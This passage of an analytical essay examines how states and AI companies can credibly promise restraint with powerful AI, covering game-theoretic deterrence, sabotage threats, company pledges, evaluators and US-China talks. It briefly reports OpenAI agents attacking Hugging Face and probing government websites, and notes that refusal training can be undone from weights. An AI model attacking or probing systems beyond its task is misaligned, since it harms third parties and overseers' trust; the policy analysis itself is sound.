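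A sunk cost does not help A show B that it is restrained. A restrained A would accept a loss of up to 30 to prevent the war. An aggressive A would accept up to 80, because it would avoid a loss of 30 and could still gain 50 later. It would therefore match any sunk cost a restrained A would accept, and B would learn nothing. Installment costs, which A incurs later whatever it does, fail for the same reason.

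Tying hands can work, because A then incurs the penalty only if it exploits its advantage. In this example, if the penalty is 50 or more, even an aggressive A gains nothing by doing so, and B can safely wait even though it still doesn't know which type it faces. With a penalty of 40, an aggressive A would still gain 10 by breaking its promise, so B would start the war as before.

A reducible cost works under the same condition. For example, A could place a deposit in escrow with an independent third party, which returns it only if A holds back. A deposit of 50 removes the gain from exploitation without relying on voters or foreign governments to punish A.

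Patell and Guest also find a case in which a penalty lets B tell whether A is aggressive or restrained. Suppose an aggressive A would lose 40 by leaving its advantage unused, for instance because B might catch up and threaten it. If the penalty for exploitation is above 80, an aggressive A would rather fight at once and lose 30 than promise restraint. B can then believe the promise, because only a restrained A makes it. However, B goes to war with every aggressive A.

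### Making the penalty large enough

The penalty for breaking a public promise may be too small to deter a state from doing so. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need them. Patell and Guest expect some penalty to remain, since the United States might prefer being admired and prosperous to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt it would be enough.

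One difficulty with penalties for breaking a promise has been called the power-shift problem. The penalty must still deter the party that made the promise after it has become much more powerful, when it may gain far more from exploitation and a sum that is large today may seem small. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, and the pain of losing a fixed sum fell in proportion, a deposit of 50 would deter no better than one of 5 does now. A deposit could grow with the economy or consist of things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts.

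The third party also has to know when to return the deposit. If it does so on a fixed date, an aggressive A can wait until then. Patell and Guest suggest placing AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American users could run the chips remotely for as long as they liked, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. A state strong enough to overpower its rivals might take the chips back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same moment, because the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack.

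The type-shift problem is that a restrained government may not stay restrained. Voters can replace its leaders, and the leaders may change their minds as dominance comes within reach. In Patell and Guest's formula, B waits only if the chance of such a change is no more than B's loss from war divided by its loss from exploitation. With the numbers above, that limit is 30 divided by 100, or 30%.

That limit applies only if the penalty is too small to stop the new leaders. A penalty of 50 that stops an aggressive A today would also stop a restrained A that later became just as aggressive, but not leaders who expected to gain 80. A therefore has to base the penalty on what its future leaders might gain, which neither side knows.

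### Taking the option away

A state could avoid this problem with what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, which makes exploitation impossible. The United States might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed for trampling, such as the ability to design new kinds of weapons. Or it might build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them, even when their operator orders them to. If B were certain that such a guarantee worked, it would wait regardless of what it thought of American intentions.

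Developers don't yet know how to build systems that reliably refuse dangerous requests, and users often get models to do things the developers tried to prevent. Removing dangerous abilities is also difficult, because they may emerge as a system becomes more generally capable. Even a system that helped only with ordinary research could contribute to a weapon that worked without any AI.

The guarantee would also have to survive from one generation of AI to the next. A system that refused to help trample a rival might still help build a successor that didn't refuse. Each system could refuse to help build a successor without the same guarantee, but then developers couldn't correct a mistake in it, and someone could use the same method to lock in malicious aims.

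Even if the guarantee were sound, B would still have to believe that all the powerful systems it knew about were safe and that there were no others. The United States would want to keep its designs secret, which makes inspection harder. Anyone with access to a model's weights can easily undo its training to refuse, so one inspection is weak evidence about the model in use a month later. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking much of the computing power in the country.

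Weapons could have built-in limits. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", which would fire only in response to an attack. A shield's owner would have a reason to fool the sensors into detecting an attack that had not happened, and an enemy would have a reason to hide a real one. A simpler limit, such as making a missile disable itself in a certain country's airspace, is harder to fool because the missile only has to detect its own location.

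Another idea is to have a machine cut the power to American military data centres if it detects an American first strike. This would be an automated threat by the United States against itself, and an enemy might try to trigger it falsely. The Iran nuclear deal had a similar structure, since United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

### Why a rival's doubts help

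Some measures need no new technology. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want an AI system to behave. It could also require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. That requirement would need to cover short operations, because a first strike with AI-designed weapons might take much less than a week. A 2014 bill on consultation covered only combat operations that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week.

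No measure of this kind would deter a state that was sure to gain 50, but B is easier to persuade to wait if it doubts that A would gain a decisive advantage. The example has so far assumed that B has no such doubt. If B puts the chance of a decisive advantage at 75%, the overall chance of exploitation falls from 40% to 30%, and B waits without any promise. If B puts it at 50%, B waits even if it thinks A is 60% likely to be aggressive.

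Small penalties also have some value when B is unsure how much A could gain. Suppose B thinks an aggressive A is equally likely to gain any amount between 0 and 100. A penalty of 25 then stops a quarter of aggressive states, which reduces the chance of exploitation from 40% to 30%, and B waits. Several weak measures could add up to such a penalty. Sunk costs remain useless, because every aggressive A would still accept at least as large a cost as a restrained one.

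B may also expect to catch up, in which case the promise only has to hold until then. But some attempts at reassurance could increase B's fear. If the United States changed its rules for secret weapons programmes to cover AI-designed weapons, B might conclude that such weapons were close. Patell and Guest think the benefits would probably outweigh this risk.

### Threatening sabotage instead

A state that doesn't trust its rival's restraint could threaten to stop the rival from gaining the advantage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that great powers would do this if a rival tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. They called the standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* lists cyberattacks on data centres and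 physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure among the means of stopping a rival. If every state expected its own project to be stopped, none would start one.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the proposal against its critics. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja rule out trust between rivals without considering whether a state could earn it by demonstrating restraint.

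MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how large a prize would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile. Suppose striking brings a loss of 10 and retaliation would add a loss of 1,000. The prize then has to exceed 1,020 if the strike has a 50% chance of destroying the enemy's weapons, and 9,100 if the chance is 10%. The paper argues that no similar threat restrains a race to build AI that matches or exceeds people in every area, because the winner would be too strong for anyone to retaliate. Under MAIM, the saboteur therefore has to act before the project succeeds, and has to know when success is near.

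Deterring a rival by threatening to sabotage its AI project requires a red line, a stage of development that the rival must not pass. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* says that stability depends on clear rules for escalation, openness about AI infrastructure, and data centres far from cities. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which gives its author's own view, replies that the red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, shares these doubts and adds that a victim might not know who had sabotaged it. He also finds it unclear whether the original paper predicts that states will behave this way or recommends that they do.

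*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk it is meant to prevent. A limit on computing power, for example, is easy to state, but a project with better algorithms could stay below it and still become dangerous. Another researcher saw merit in such crude rules, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

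A vague line doesn't show the rival how far it can safely go, but it has the same drawbacks as in the example of the ten slices. The rival may not believe that the saboteur would risk war over an early step, and the saboteur may target a project that would have stopped short of a clear line.

Poor observation also leads to attacks on projects that have held back. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* names the difficulty in its title, and the running game gives an idea of its size. Suppose a state gains 10 by crossing the line unhindered and loses 30 if a rival wrecks its project. The rival attacks whenever its spies report a crossing. Their reports are equally accurate whether or not a crossing has occurred, so with 80% accuracy, a state that holds back still faces a 20% chance of attack. The table shows how accurate the reports have to be before holding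 back is the better choice:

| Gain from crossing | If sabotage always works | If sabotage works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 71% |
| 120 | 83% | No accuracy is enough |
| 1,000 | 97% | No accuracy is enough |

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect superintelligence to be a very large prize, so the lower rows apply unless the victim's loss from sabotage would also be far greater than 30. In its essay, MIRI doubts that sabotage could reliably stop a project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

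Sabotage and restraint both depend on seeing what a rival is building. A rival could use inspections either to confirm that an American system was harmless or to decide that it was time to strike, so a state with something to hide has two reasons to refuse them.

### What AI companies have promised

A company with a lead in AI also wants others to believe that it will hold back when its systems become dangerous. How far a promise binds it depends on what breaking the promise would cost, who could see the breach, and whether the promise depends on rivals:

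| Promise | Cost of breaking it | Who could see a breach | Dependence on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate | Reputation | Everyone if it rewrites the policy, mostly insiders if it ignores the policy | None until February 2026 |
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Reputation | The evaluators, and the public if they may publish | No formal condition |
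| The White House accord | Reputation, and perhaps regulation | Everyone if there is no auditor, few people if the auditor is weak | No formal condition |

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it revised its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The earlier promise was not strictly a commitment, because Anthropic could end it by publishing a new policy. It made the change openly, so anyone who had relied on the promise at least knew it had been dropped.

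Developers have a reason to make a pause depend on their rivals, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, like a player that cooperates alone in the prisoner's dilemma. But if every developer promised to pause only when it had a significant lead, at most one would pause at any time, and none would in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. A promise to pause if the main rivals also paused would avoid this, provided each could check that the others had stopped.

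### Letting evaluators in

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to letting independent evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Such a promise is valuable mainly because the evaluators could reveal breaches of other promises.

The companies soon tried to limit what the evaluators could reveal. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over publication to protect trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position towards some evaluators. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions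 and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not seek the right to approve whole reports.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. An evaluator that could lose a valuable partner by publishing bad news is poorly placed to reveal a broken promise.

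OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less.

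On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in one large training run, although METR had proposed a much broader survey. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The three dismissed employees also think the company has retreated from its pledge.

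OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. The accord calls only for an external auditor or evaluator, not employee-level access. A company that measures itself against the weaker of two promises can fall short of the stronger one without admitting it. Altman's pledge was still useful because it was specific enough for outsiders to notice the difference.

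Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish anything it learns only from talking to employees, but it can say when OpenAI refuses. If OpenAI confirmed every harmless finding, a refusal would suggest a harmful one, just as silence suggested weakness in Sobel's arms race. But a refusal would reveal little if OpenAI also refused many harmless requests to protect trade secrets.

Even with full access, evaluators would be limited because they are still learning how to test AI systems. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test's specific settings. An evaluator may therefore be able to confirm that a company kept its promise to run a test, but not that the model is safe.

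### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an accord at the White House. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments with four layers. Each company is to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and board oversight.

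The accord names no penalty for a breach, but the most plausible one is regulation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Suppose compliance costs a company 5 and regulation would cost it 50. The company gains by complying if a breach would raise the chance of regulation by more than 10 percentage points. Trump made such a response less likely when he praised the companies for their "self-policing" and signalled that he would let them continue. Regulation would also apply to the companies that had complied, so a company that breached the accord would bear only part of the cost it caused.

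According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed with officials on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same day. The dates are an improvement, because anyone can see whether a company has hired an auditor on time. It will be much harder to see whether the auditor has enough access to find problems, and the company can still choose an auditor that won't look closely.

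### Pauses in training as signals

A pause in training is closer to a sunk cost than to a promise, because the company immediately loses time and revenue that it can't recover by behaving well later. In August 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models, this time after agents had probed American government websites.

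In Patell and Guest's game, sunk costs don't show whether a state is restrained, because an aggressive state would pay more than a restrained one. Pauses can be more informative, because a careful company gets some benefit from pausing itself. Suppose a pause costs any company 40 in lost business, but a careful company values avoiding accidents at 25, so its net loss is 15. If public trust is worth 30 to each company, only the careful one pauses. But if a careless company could use that trust to fend off regulation and keep cutting corners, trust might be worth 80 to it, and it would pause too.

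A pause is also weaker evidence of care if it follows a public scandal than if it starts before outsiders know of any problem, because after a scandal even a careless company has much to gain by looking careful. OpenAI's August pause came after it had publicly admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The September pause came only a few hours after the company's own disclosure, so it was not simply a response to public pressure over those incidents.

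Outsiders also have to know that the pause is real. Other states can see a costly troop mobilisation, but a company can announce a pause and secretly continue training. Embedded evaluators could check this if their agreements allowed them to see all the large training runs, but METR's assessment covers only one. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, so the length of the pause depends on its own judgement.

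### Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ little in substance, although the White House wrote of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and China's State Council wrote of AI. The next exchange was due by November.

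Trump and Xi discussed AI at a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his statement and the account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. In Xinhua's account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, which is a proposal rather than an agreement.

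The understanding that Bessent described is broader than the earlier informal one about nuclear weapons, but vaguer. "Involved" could mean that a commander makes the decision, or that an officer has 30 seconds to object to a machine's decision. Neither side has said which military actions are major. Each could therefore build very different systems and claim to have kept its word.

A government could secretly break the understanding with little risk, because software that acts without human approval can look the same from outside as software that waits for it. Spies or defectors might expose the breach, but the main penalty would then be that the other side stopped observing the understanding too. That would deter only a government that preferred human control on both sides to machine control on both sides. If each government feared above all that the other's machines would act faster, each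 would have a reason to automate first.

The incident channel requires less of either side. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models. Messages through the channel are cheap talk, but neither government wants a war over an agent that nobody ordered to attack. The two governments can therefore inform each other, as the ally and its patron did in the example of the brigades, as long as most incidents are real accidents. As with an operator's admission, a warning is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything.

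Progress has been slow. In Shenzhen, the two sides had not yet settled how the channel would work, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, and Trump told the summit that the United States would oppose any "globalist" regulation of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that disputes over the export of advanced chips also continue. American limits on those exports are meant to preserve a lead in AI, which is the advantage that a promise of restraint would have to cover. Neither government has announced what it would do with such a lead.
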